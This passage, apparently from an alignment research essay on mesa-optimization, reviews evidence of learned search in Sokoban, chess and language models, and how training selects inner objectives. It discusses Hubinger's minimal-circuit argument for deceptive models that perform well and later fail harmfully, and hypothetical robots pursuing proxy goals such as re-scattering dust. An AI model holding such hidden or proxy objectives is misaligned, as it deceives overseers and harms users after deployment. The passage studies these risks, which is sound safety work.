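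Wentworth's shortcuts greatly reduce total computation, but they don't remove the limit on sequential steps. A network has to solve the easier problem before it can use the answer as a guide to the full one, and it can do this only a few times within 50 steps.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes this choice in another way. A direct optimizer works out a new answer to each problem, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer learns from many solved problems how to go straight from a problem to an answer. It is called amortized because the work of learning is spread over all its later uses.

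Suppose a direct search takes 1,000 units of computation per problem, while a learned function takes 10 million units to train and then one unit per problem. After about 10,000 problems, the learned function will have used less computation in total. It works only if the problems resemble one another, because it learns what they have in common. When they do, amortized methods like this one can be faster by many orders of magnitude, according to *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization*.

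In the two-level model, tuning is amortized optimization and x measures direct optimization. Millidge thinks the difference matters for safety because a direct optimizer, given enough computing time, can keep finding better moves that look nothing like its earlier ones. An amortized optimizer mostly extends patterns from its training, so extra computation should bring fewer surprises.

Nearly all neural networks are trained to be amortized optimizers. Whether they also search internally then depends on whether the best learned function for some problems contains a direct optimizer. Millidge thinks this is possible, but he doubts that a powerful direct optimizer would fit into a single fixed-length pass with no loops. He stresses that he is quite uncertain about this.

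He also expects advanced systems to combine heuristics with search, as AlphaGo did. People seem to do something similar, acting mostly out of habit and planning when a problem is new or important. In such a hybrid, the two methods complement each other, because good heuristics reduce the computation that search needs.

### Would the smallest circuit search?

If limits on computation discourage inner search, developers might be able to use those limits as a safeguard. Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018) raised a theoretical version of this idea for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. The minimal circuit for a problem is the one that solves it with the fewest gates. Christiano conjectured that a minimal circuit never contains a daemon, meaning a reasoner that has its own goals and solves the problem only because doing so serves them.

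Christiano's intuition is that such a reasoner wastes gates, because at some point it has to work out that it should make good predictions. A circuit that always makes good predictions can leave out this reasoning, which makes it smaller and removes the risk that the reasoning will one day reach the opposite conclusion. Christiano had no proof. Daemons had no exact definition, and a daemon's reasoning might be so tangled with the rest of the circuit that no efficient procedure could remove it. Hubinger and colleagues later suggested a broader conjecture, that a minimal circuit cannot be an inner search of any kind.

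Hubinger then argued against Christiano's version in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). His construction starts from a set of tasks such as "here are some labelled pictures; now label this new one". A circuit could contain either a ready-made classifier for each task or a learning procedure that produces classifiers as needed. If each classifier takes 10,000 gates and the learning procedure takes a million, the learning procedure is smaller than all the classifiers combined once there are more than 100 tasks.

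Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit that does well enough on the whole set of tasks uses such a learning procedure. He also assumes that for at least one task, this procedure finds a deceptive model, which performs well at first and later fails in a harmful way. He then combines all the tasks into one large task, which begins by picking one of them at random. A circuit's expected score on the large task is its average score on the set, so the same circuit is minimal for both. The large task therefore has a minimal circuit that behaves deceptively whenever a task with a deceptive model is picked. The pressure to use few gates applies to the circuit, but not to the models it finds and runs.

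One commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn anything, when it could just contain the right answers. Hubinger replied that storing the answers would take too large a circuit if there were enough tasks. For instance, no circuit could store the lowest point of every possible bowl-shaped curve, but gradient descent can find it for any of them. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would not work, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to beat learning.

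Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the assumption about search or any fact about deception, so it would work equally well for any other property of a circuit's behaviour. The proof shows that if the minimal circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, then there is also a single task whose minimal circuit has it. The reverse is trivially true, so the proof replaces one open question with an equivalent one. Hubinger answered that search serves to make his assumptions plausible.

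The construction therefore does little to settle whether efficient systems search, because it assumes that the most efficient one does, which Vendrov disputes. He adds that gradient descent doesn't select for minimal circuits, since the designers fix the network's size before training. The construction does show that limiting computation would not by itself guarantee safety if an efficient system had to learn or search as it ran.

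### What written reasoning changes

Vendrov's 50 steps are the limit for a single pass through a network. A language model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers makes 10,000 passes, and each can use the tokens from earlier passes. That allows up to 500,000 steps in sequence. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares the text to scratch paper. The model can write down a partial result and start its next step from there.

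*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews theoretical results on transformers, the type of network used in most language models. Nearly all of them indicate that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using gates that count their inputs. With enough written steps, transformers can solve problems that researchers believe are well outside this class, and with no limit on the text's length, they can run any computer program.

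According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates by writing T steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps makes more problems solvable.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested small transformers on a task that amounts to following a long series of rearrangements of five objects and reporting the overall result, with 60 possible answers. Transformers trained with written steps got every answer right at every length tested. Erasing the steps reduced their accuracy to chance. Those trained without written steps failed once the series became too long for their number of layers.

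But keeping track of five objects is not a search. These results show that written reasoning makes a long search possible. Like the argument from logic gates, they don't show that training will produce one.

The two-level model shows how much the extra room could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task and the limits of a single pass hold x to 6 bits. The best total is then about 16 bits, 10 of them from tuning. Without that limit, the best total is 100 bits, all from search. So if the model's other assumptions hold, training has far more to gain from a search than it did when Vendrov wrote.

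Written reasoning probably also makes it easier for training to produce search. Text on the internet often shows people trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again, so a model that has learned to imitate it already has many of the parts of a search. If developers then reward correct answers, training can reinforce whichever of these habits help. If they don't penalize length, a long search doesn't reduce the reward.

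Some developers deliberately train models to search. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) uses training examples that vary how far the model backtracks, to teach it to keep track of alternatives.

It is harder to tell how much of the written text affects the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a study in which removing half of the reasoning barely affected a model's performance. This is consistent with the rearrangement experiment, since a model may write at length about a question it could have answered in one pass. On other questions the text clearly matters. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 result in which a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 20.6% with written steps and 5.2% when it had learned to answer without them. That model was tiny by current standards, and a newer one can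 probably solve most such problems in a single pass.

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) looks for traces of search in three open models, using problems with more than one valid solution. The models wrote more on problems where a standard search procedure would run into more dead ends, which the paper calls weak evidence. The paper also compares two statistical descriptions of the models' answers. The one based on an imperfect search predicted new answers better for one model, and the other description did better for the remaining two.

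### The case for heuristics in 2026

Some writers still think that heuristics explain most of what language models do. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) states the strongest form of this view, that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. It suggests a test using chess with slightly altered rules. A player that relies on stored patterns should play much worse after the change, whereas one that searches can apply the new rules immediately.

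*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) proposes a less extreme version, in which a model contains a huge number of short procedures and combines them by writing text. The post argues that general-purpose search would be awkward for such a system, because a search has to keep track of many plans and each token carries only about ten bits from one pass to the next.

Commenters pointed out that a later pass can also read the internal states of earlier passes, which hold far more than ten bits. But information can reach a later pass this way only by moving up to a higher layer, so this route ends after about 100 layers. Information that has to last longer must go through the text. According to the post, long written reasoning complicates its own account.

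Both sides may be right, because a model can use heuristics within each forward pass and still search across thousands of passes, linked by the text it writes. Millidge describes written reasoning in roughly this way, as a very basic form of direct optimization by an otherwise amortized system. On that view, Vendrov's objection still applies to a single pass but is much weaker for the system as a whole.

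A long search doesn't have to take place in text, either. Some networks pass their internal states through the same layers repeatedly before producing output. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such networks can perform any deterministic computation that written reasoning can, in the same number of rounds. The model in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* works this way, and its exploration phase was 54% shorter when the researchers replaced the wrong options with implausible ones. It therefore seems to explore longer when the alternatives are hard to rule out.

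Long agent runs extend the limits further. A coding agent can write a program, run the tests, return to an earlier version if the results get worse, and keep notes on what it has tried. The notes give it the kind of memory that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour search. Unlike Demski's missile, it can also undo many of its steps, because it can restore files. Such an agent is searching through versions of a program, even if each pass uses only heuristics.

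The tests and the user's request make part of the criterion in such a run easy to read, but they rarely determine all of it. When two versions pass the tests, or when there are no tests, the agent has to judge which version to keep and when to stop, and it bases those judgements on whatever training has put into its parameters.

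## What searches have been found inside trained networks, and can their targets be changed?

Researchers have looked for planning inside trained networks by reading and editing their activations. Most have studied games, because the rules are clear and plans are easy to check. For the argument about inner objectives, it matters whether a network compares several lines of play or follows only one, because a network needs a standard for choosing only if it compares alternatives. If it has such a standard, we can ask whether someone could change it without changing the rest of the search.

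### Reading a plan is not enough

Researchers usually start with a probe, like the one that decoded a rough map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. But a network doesn't necessarily have a plan just because a probe can predict what it will do ten steps from now. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives a simple example. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no plan because it only has to add two each time, yet a probe could probably predict many of its future outputs.

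Even a genuine plan might have no effect on behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot copies its route into a log that no other part of the robot uses. Anyone who reads the log can predict where the robot will go, but editing the log won't change the route.

A probe can also do some of the planning itself. A large one might compute the route from the positions of the walls and boxes in a game. Researchers therefore keep probes small and check how well the same kind of probe does on the raw input or on an untrained network.

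To show that a network uses a plan, researchers have to change the network's activations. They can set some to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from a different input (patching), or add a vector to them (steering). If the output then changes in the way they would expect from the supposed plan, the network was using that information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the term "planning-compatible representations" for what a probe can reveal, and calls a planning site "causally active" only if patching shows that it affects the output.

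### Sokoban plans

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a type of network that did very well at this game. They trained it by reward alone, without giving it a model of the game or a planning algorithm.

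The network still behaved like a planner. It learned from relatively little data and coped with different numbers of boxes. Its solve rate rose by 4.7% when it received the opening position ten times before it had to move. In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that such a network often paused for a few steps before acting, and that the plan they read with probes changed faster during these pauses. These results suggest planning, but a complicated set of heuristics might also benefit from extra time.

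Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the network's plan. They guessed that, for every square, the network might record the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Probes with only 160 parameters predicted both directions from the network's activations far more accurately than similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

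The routes formed gradually, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, a longer route replaced an obvious one that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves, the plans kept improving.

For the causal test, they designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short route. They then edited the network's activations, adding the pattern that their probe associated with "never" on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the pattern for the direction that leads into it. The edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route.

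| Edited route | Success, by layer edited | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The plans therefore influence what the network does. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another kind of network and in an agent playing a simplified Pac-Man, but they left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

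### How the Sokoban network chooses a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account so far of a learned planner. The planner is a DRC network with three layers, which it runs three times per move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of the 96 channels store routes, and they call these path channels. For example, a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

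Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. There are more than 37 path channels, but erasing just 37 of them, chosen at random, still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

Direct edits to these channels also worked better than edits based on earlier probes. Editing the channels for the player's movement produced the intended action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probe-based edits. The probes had placed some weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. For box movements the difference was small, 86.3% against 82.5%.

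The network builds a route in stages. Some of its weights mark a short piece of path next to each box and each target. Other groups of weights, the plan extension kernels, then lengthen these pieces square by square. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

When a path runs into a wall, the wall square gets a negative number. The extension kernels carry this number back along the path, weakening the path until another branch can take over, which is a form of backtracking. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative numbers at one wall positive, and the network kept a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same edit stopped the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for the next few moves, where negative numbers have other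 uses.

If two routes leave the same square, their channels suppress each other, and the slightly stronger one soon eliminates the other. Removing the connections between the channels left both routes active. So this network compares candidate routes, though it usually has only a few per box to choose from.

Its criterion is less obvious. The training reward deducts 0.1 for every move, which could lead the network to rank routes by length. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two unfinished plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7. When each plan had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer route. When the longer plan had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter route.

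The network favours the route that connects first or, if both connect at the same time, the one with stronger activation. Paths grow at a steady pace, so in normal play the shorter route usually connects first and the network appears to minimize length. Speed of connection is a proxy for length, and the two criteria favoured different routes only when someone edited the plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is an agentic mesa-optimizer. The evidence for an inner search is strong, and they found the same structures in four other separately trained networks. The definition by Hubinger and colleagues also requires an explicitly represented objective, and the evidence for that is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the path channels to a value function, but these numbers don't record a route's length. The preference for short routes comes from how fast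 paths grow, and some directions have an advantage because their weights are larger. The criterion is therefore spread over the whole mechanism, so there is no single place where it could be replaced.

The weights behind the competition between routes also developed early, reaching their final pattern after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Gradient descent did reach a search in this network, despite the worry that it can't because a half-built search is useless. But the network's memory is laid out like the board, which makes growing paths unusually easy.

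### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that pairs a neural network with a hand-programmed tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

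They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In a typical puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where Black has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on the third move, counting both sides' moves. If the network looks ahead, it should need information about the rook's destination to choose the knight move.

The network handles each square of the board separately, much as a language model handles tokens, so Jenner and colleagues could patch one square at a time. They took the replacement activations from a slightly altered position in which the original move was weaker. Patching the destination square of the third move in layer 10 reduced the odds of the right first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. On a logarithmic scale, this effect was more than three times as large as the largest effect of patching any unrelated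 square.

They also traced one route this information takes. A component in layer 12 often copies information from the destination of the third move to that of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, would cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

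This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, but Jenner and colleagues point out that they examined only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied that question using positions where two first moves were about equally good. Corrupting the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if the two lines compete.

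The result is suggestive but does not identify a step that scores the lines. Cruz found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, with weaker effects for more distant ones. The mechanism also depended on the type of position, with one component more important when checkmate was near and another when it was not. Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

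Leela is also a favourable case. It was trained to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so a network that could reproduce part of such a search would have scored well. Jenner and colleagues add that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Leela's network doesn't always act on what its look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer, but the network finally chose a different one. Some of the rejected moves were immediate checkmates.

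Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The look-ahead was working normally, but the final choice did not reflect it. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. Leela's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the chosen move in 97.0% of the puzzles.

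They suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible. To test this, they steered the network in layer 13 so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that produces Leela's training targets, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move, so the training objective did not cause the mistakes. Leela had probably learned to play safely in ordinary positions and carried the habit over to puzzles where it does harm.

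These puzzles are a real example of the robot whose planner works perfectly while an older program controls the wheels. Someone who completely understood the look-ahead would still have predicted the wrong move, because a search criterion predicts behaviour only if the rest of the network uses the search's result to choose what to do.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A language model can often pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that small transformers do this by running a form of gradient descent within a single forward pass. If so, these transformers contain an inner optimizer in a fairly literal sense.

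For example, suppose the prompt gives the pairs x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, and asks for y when x = 3. We could fit the line y = wx by reducing the squared error ½Σ(wx − y)². At w = 0 the slope of the error is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10, so one step with a learning rate of 0.2 gives w = 2 and a prediction of 6.

Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, and a simplified form of it can reach the same answer without ever writing down w. It multiplies the new x by each old x, which gives 3 and 6. It then uses these as weights for the old values of y and scales the sum by 0.2:

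0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6

In general, the prediction after one step from zero is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x), where η is the learning rate. Such a layer computes this kind of sum.

Like training, this process improves one solution step by step instead of comparing a list of candidates. The arithmetic already contains the slope of the squared error, so the network does not store the error as a separate quantity. A different criterion, such as the largest single error, would require different arithmetic. The process serves only to make predictions accurate, so Taufeeque and colleagues are right to say that it is not agentic behaviour.

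### Planned words in language models

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

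*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* singles out the rhyme experiment because most earlier studies only looked for traces of a future word, and some took a successful probe as proof of planning. By the paper's stricter definition, a model plans only if it works backwards from the goal and produces text that leads up to it. The rhyme experiment meets this standard, since changing the planned word also changed the words before it. The paper finds that this kind of planning emerges as models grow.

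The rhyme case involves at least two candidate words, so it is more than planning along a single path. But nobody has isolated the step that selected "rabbit" over "habit", or the criterion it used. Presumably the word has to rhyme and make sense, but this is a guess from the result. Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt the researchers examined, whereas an explanation based on a network's weights applies to every input.

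The looped model in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* shows competing candidates more clearly. It usually settles on one of several answers to a question, but when none of them is correct, its probability stays spread across them. This suggests that it checks the options against some criterion rather than just drifting towards one of them. However, the question supplies the candidates, and the experiments only changed the options and did not locate the check inside the model.

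### Search trees in written reasoning

When a model reasons in text, its candidates are much easier to find. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) uses GPT-5 to turn another language model's written reasoning about a board game into a tree. Each branch from the root is a move the model considered, and each branch from that move is a reply it expected. The paper concludes that the model's planning is short-sighted.

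*TsuGO* (2026) applies a similar method to life-and-death problems in Go, in which a player has to save or capture a group of stones. Its trees also record whether the model judged the end of each line to be a win, a loss or undetermined. They keep the order in which the model considered the moves, so a return to an earlier first move counts as backtracking. Some companies show only a summary of their models' reasoning, and *TsuGO* treats these summaries as visible traces of a search rather than complete records.

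Trees like these contain both candidates and evaluations. But a tree read from the model's text, like a plan read with a probe, may not have affected the answer. Finding out whether a branch did requires an experiment that deletes or changes it. In the earlier results on erased reasoning, such changes sometimes ruined the answer and sometimes hardly affected it.

Developers can also train for this kind of search. In *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) use tasks such as finding a short delivery route. One program checks that each step is allowed, and another scores the finished plan. In one version of the training, a search that uses the language model finds good plans, and the model then learns to imitate the steps of the best ones.

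They prove a limit that fits the earlier account of bits. If the best plan is equally likely to be any of N plans, then

chance of finding it ≤ (I + log 2) ÷ log N

where I is the information about the best plan that the search has gathered. With 1,024 plans and logarithms to base two, a success rate of 50% requires at least 4 bits. If the number of plans grows, the model has to search longer or learn more from each step.

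In this set-up, engineers wrote the score that selects the training examples, but the trained model does not necessarily contain a copy of that score. The model might instead have learned which steps tend to come early in good routes, which would be amortized optimization of the kind Millidge describes.

The table compares the systems. A criterion counts as separable if someone could replace it without rebuilding the rest of the search.

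| System | Several candidates? | Evaluation step? | Separable criterion? | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Yes, a few routes per box | Yes, routes suppress each other | No, it is spread over many weights | Editing a plan changes the route |
| Leela's chess network | At least two lines in some positions | Not located | Not located | Corrupting the square of a future move changes the first move |
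| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | At least two words | Not located | Not located | Suppressing a planned word changes the whole line |
| Small transformers fitting a line | No, one solution improves in steps | Only as the slope of the error | No, the arithmetic contains it | Mainly a match with gradient descent |
| Looped language model | Yes, but the question supplies them | Probably | Not located | Easier options shorten the exploration |
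| Written reasoning | Yes | Yes, as written verdicts | Partly, where the prompt states the goal | Erasing text has mixed effects |

The Sokoban network is the only one with candidates, an evaluation step and a mechanism that researchers have traced down to the weights. It is small and plays only one game.

### Replacing the target

If researchers could find a search and its criterion, they might not have to worry about which criterion training had favoured. Wentworth proposed replacing it. As *the pointer resolution problem* describes this proposal, researchers would choose an aim for the AI, such as carrying out the user's intentions, and find the AI's internal concept of that aim. They would then find the search and rewire it to look for whatever fits the concept.

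Changing a search's target is attractive because nobody would have to define "the user's intentions" in code. A capable AI has to understand people quite well to predict what they do, so it may already have a better concept of those intentions than any engineer could write. The engineer would only have to connect that concept to the search.

This assumes that the AI has a suitable concept, which is uncertain. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that even if an AI has concepts for the things people care about, these may be very fuzzy. A fuzzy concept might be good enough for ordinary conversation but fail as a search criterion, because a strong search will find the cases where the concept is wrong.

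The proposal also assumes that the AI has a general search that accepts a new target. One critic expected this to be false for the systems that matter most, and preferred methods that still help when the tools for reading networks are poor. For example, if researchers could tell only that an AI was thinking about how to make pathogens, they could raise an alarm, but that knowledge wouldn't help them install a new target.

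Another objection is that a search's shortcuts may suit only its old target, as with the distance estimate in A*. The search in Stockfish, a leading chess program, could in principle look for anything. But if its target were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, its rules for judging who is winning would be misleading and its stored endgame solutions would be useless. Shortcuts that depend on the surroundings and not on the goal would still work. In the Sokoban network, these include the negative numbers that walls put into a path, since a wall blocks the way whatever the goal is.

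### How far the edits have gone

An early experiment that resembles retargeting used a network that moves a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues found eleven channels that track where the cheese is. They could partly control where the mouse went by editing these channels. In some cases, raising the activation at one position in a single channel was enough to draw the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze.

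The edit may have changed where the mouse takes the cheese to be, rather than its goal. A real mouse tricked into thinking that its cheese is in another corner will go there, but it will still be after cheese. To replace the criterion, an edit would have to make the network look for something else, such as water, and find it in new mazes without being given its location. The experiment also doesn't show that the network searches, because a simple rule for moving towards the highest activation could produce the same result.

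The Sokoban edits by Bush and colleagues changed even less of the objective. They made the network take a longer route, but a run counted as a success only if the boxes still ended up on the same targets. In most levels, the network kept its goal and reached it by the longer route.

Another edit strengthened the Sokoban search without changing its target. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones the paths it planned faded before they connected. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain its memory by 1.2, and the network could then solve a 40 × 40 level it had previously failed. With larger factors, the planning sometimes got stuck on a wrong path.

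The rhyme experiment comes closer. The planned word is a target, and when it was replaced, the model rewrote the line to reach the new one, so the edit did retarget the model within that line. But it changed only the chosen word, not the criterion the model used to choose it, so the model would choose a rhyme for the next couplet in the usual way.

Steering Leela towards riskier play arguably comes closest to changing a criterion. It altered how much one consideration counts in every position, and the choice of moves shifted to match. But it only adjusted a preference within a network that still plays to win, and did not involve finding a criterion and replacing it with another.

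A convincing test would change the search's criterion once, without further intervention. For instance, researchers might modify the Sokoban network to push boxes into corners instead of onto targets, then check whether it plans sensible routes to corners in new levels. It would still have to go around walls, abandon blocked paths and choose between alternatives. If it managed only the routes the researchers had specified, they would have changed its plans but not its criterion.

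Leela's forgotten puzzles suggest that even this might not be enough in a larger system. If someone gave Leela's look-ahead a new target, the last layers could still override the result in favour of a safe move. An engineer would have to find every part of the network that affects the choice of move, including the parts that do no searching.

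## Which criterion does training favour?

In the nested formula of Hubinger and colleagues, training scores only the policy, so the score can't favour either of two inner objectives that lead to the same behaviour in every training episode. Which objective the policy ends up with then depends on other things, such as how easily gradient descent reaches each one.

In the red-door mazes, nothing in the training data showed whether doors or redness earned the reward. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case where the data do show what earns the reward, but training still doesn't favour an agent that pursues it over one that pursues something else. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends only on the lamp. An agent whose inner objective is to press the button and one whose inner objective is to have the lamp on will both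 press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward.

Anyone could work out from the timing that the lamp earns the reward, because the reward comes ten seconds after the press. But training changes parameters according to the reward they earn, and an agent that aims at the button loses no reward here.

A disagreement between two criteria affects training only if it leads to different scores. To separate the two objectives, the developers could disconnect the button in some episodes and put a working switch on the wall. The agent that aims at light would use the switch, while the other would keep pressing the dead button and earn nothing. Disconnecting the button alone would not be enough, because neither agent could turn on the lamp and both would score zero.

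### What a disagreement is worth

A toy calculation shows how much such episodes could matter. Suppose "press the button" is simpler than "turn on the lamp", so the odds start at 4 to 1 that training will produce the button objective. Suppose also that each episode in which the button objective earns less than the lamp objective halves those odds. After k such episodes, the odds are

4 × (1/2)^k

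| Disagreements | Odds of button against lamp | Chance of the button objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 to 256 | 0.4% |

Episodes in which the two objectives earn the same reward don't appear in the formula, so a million of them would leave the odds at 4 to 1.

If each bit of extra simplicity doubles an objective's odds, starting odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a two-bit advantage in simplicity, and each disagreement cancels one bit. A proxy 20 bits simpler than the intended goal would start with odds of about a million to one, and 20 disagreements would make the odds even.

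The figures are invented, and gradient descent doesn't literally track odds. The effect of a real episode depends on how much reward the agent loses and on what the network has already learned. Training also usually involves more than one proxy. The episode with the wall switch distinguishes "turn on the lamp" from "press the button", but not from "make the room bright". To make that second distinction, the developers would need an episode in which the agent could brighten the room by opening the blinds but would get no reward for it.

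Hubinger and colleagues discuss adversarial training, which deliberately looks for such episodes. To make the intended goal the easiest to reach, it would have to find, for every easier goal, a situation where the two call for different actions and following the intended goal scores better. If ease of reaching a goal depends only on its length in bits, about a billion goals are shorter than a 30-bit goal, and each extra bit doubles that number. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the task becomes exponentially harder as the intended goal becomes more complex.

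But one situation can expose many rivals at once. If each new situation exposed half of the remaining rivals, about 30 situations would be enough to expose a billion. The difficulty is finding situations that expose the rivals nobody has thought of.

### Does a stronger search expose its own proxy?

One example in the 2019 paper is a cleaning robot whose inner objective is to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible. In training, this cleans the floor. Once deployed, the robot finds that it can scatter the dust again and carry on sweeping.

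If its search were stronger, the robot might find this trick during training. The floor would then be dirty at the end of the episode, the robot would lose reward, and training would change it. Suppose a weak planner finds such a trick in one episode out of 10,000 and a strong planner in one out of 100. Over 1,000 episodes, the weak planner produces 0.1 disagreements on average and the strong one produces ten. In the toy calculation, the odds in favour of the proxy are then still about 3.7 to 1 with the weak planner, but 1 to 256 with the strong one. This suggests that a stronger inner search might help training remove the search's own proxy, though an experiment could prove that inference wrong.

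Even if the inference is right, it applies only to tricks that are possible in training. If the robot had no way to empty its dust bag in the training rooms, its behaviour there would never show that its criterion favoured emptying the bag, however well it planned.

For training to favour the intended goal of a clean floor, the reward also has to fall when the robot just pushes the dust to the edges. Suppose the reward depends on a photograph of the middle of the room. A robot that pushes the dust to the edges earns as much per room as one that cleans the whole floor, and it finishes sooner. Whenever finishing sooner raises the score, training favours the robot that aims at a good photograph. If the odds started at 4 to 1 in favour of the intended goal and each such episode halved them, ten episodes would reduce them to 1 to 256.

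When the inner objective differs from the scoring, training pushes it towards what the scoring rewards. That is the intended goal only if the scoring is accurate in the situations that a strong search finds. The experiments with reward models and the maze planner give reason to doubt this, because strong selection tended to find cases where the scoring was wrong.

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "suboptimality alignment" for cases where a system behaves well only because it makes mistakes. In their example, a robot's inner objective is to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. If this happens during training, the robot loses reward and training can correct the objective, but after training there is nothing to correct it.

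### Why proxies may have a head start

The head start of 4 to 1 was an assumption, but Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect one. For example, proxies save computation, because training can establish in advance which things usually lead to reward. Suppose an animal has time to judge 50 plans by how much food they would provide, but predicting how many descendants it would have under each plan takes twice as long. It could then judge only 25 plans by descendants, which is one bit less selection. It would also make mistakes in the longer calculation, so aiming at food might produce more descendants than aiming at descendants does.

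A proxy works only if it correlates fairly reliably with the real objective. A more complex environment makes the long calculation harder and offers more proxies, so it should strengthen the pressure towards proxies. Penalties on running time discourage inner search, but if a search arises anyway, they favour one that uses a proxy that is quick to compute.

Proxies can also be easier to describe. Many goals other than the intended one fit the training data, and some of them probably have shorter descriptions. The intended goal needs an especially long description if the system's inputs contain little information about it, because training then has to put all of that information into the parameters.

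Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argues that a simpler goal saves few parameters in a large model that already understands the world. Such a model needs a detailed concept of the intended goal anyway, so making it the model's goal only requires a pointer to that concept. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters in a model with a trillion.

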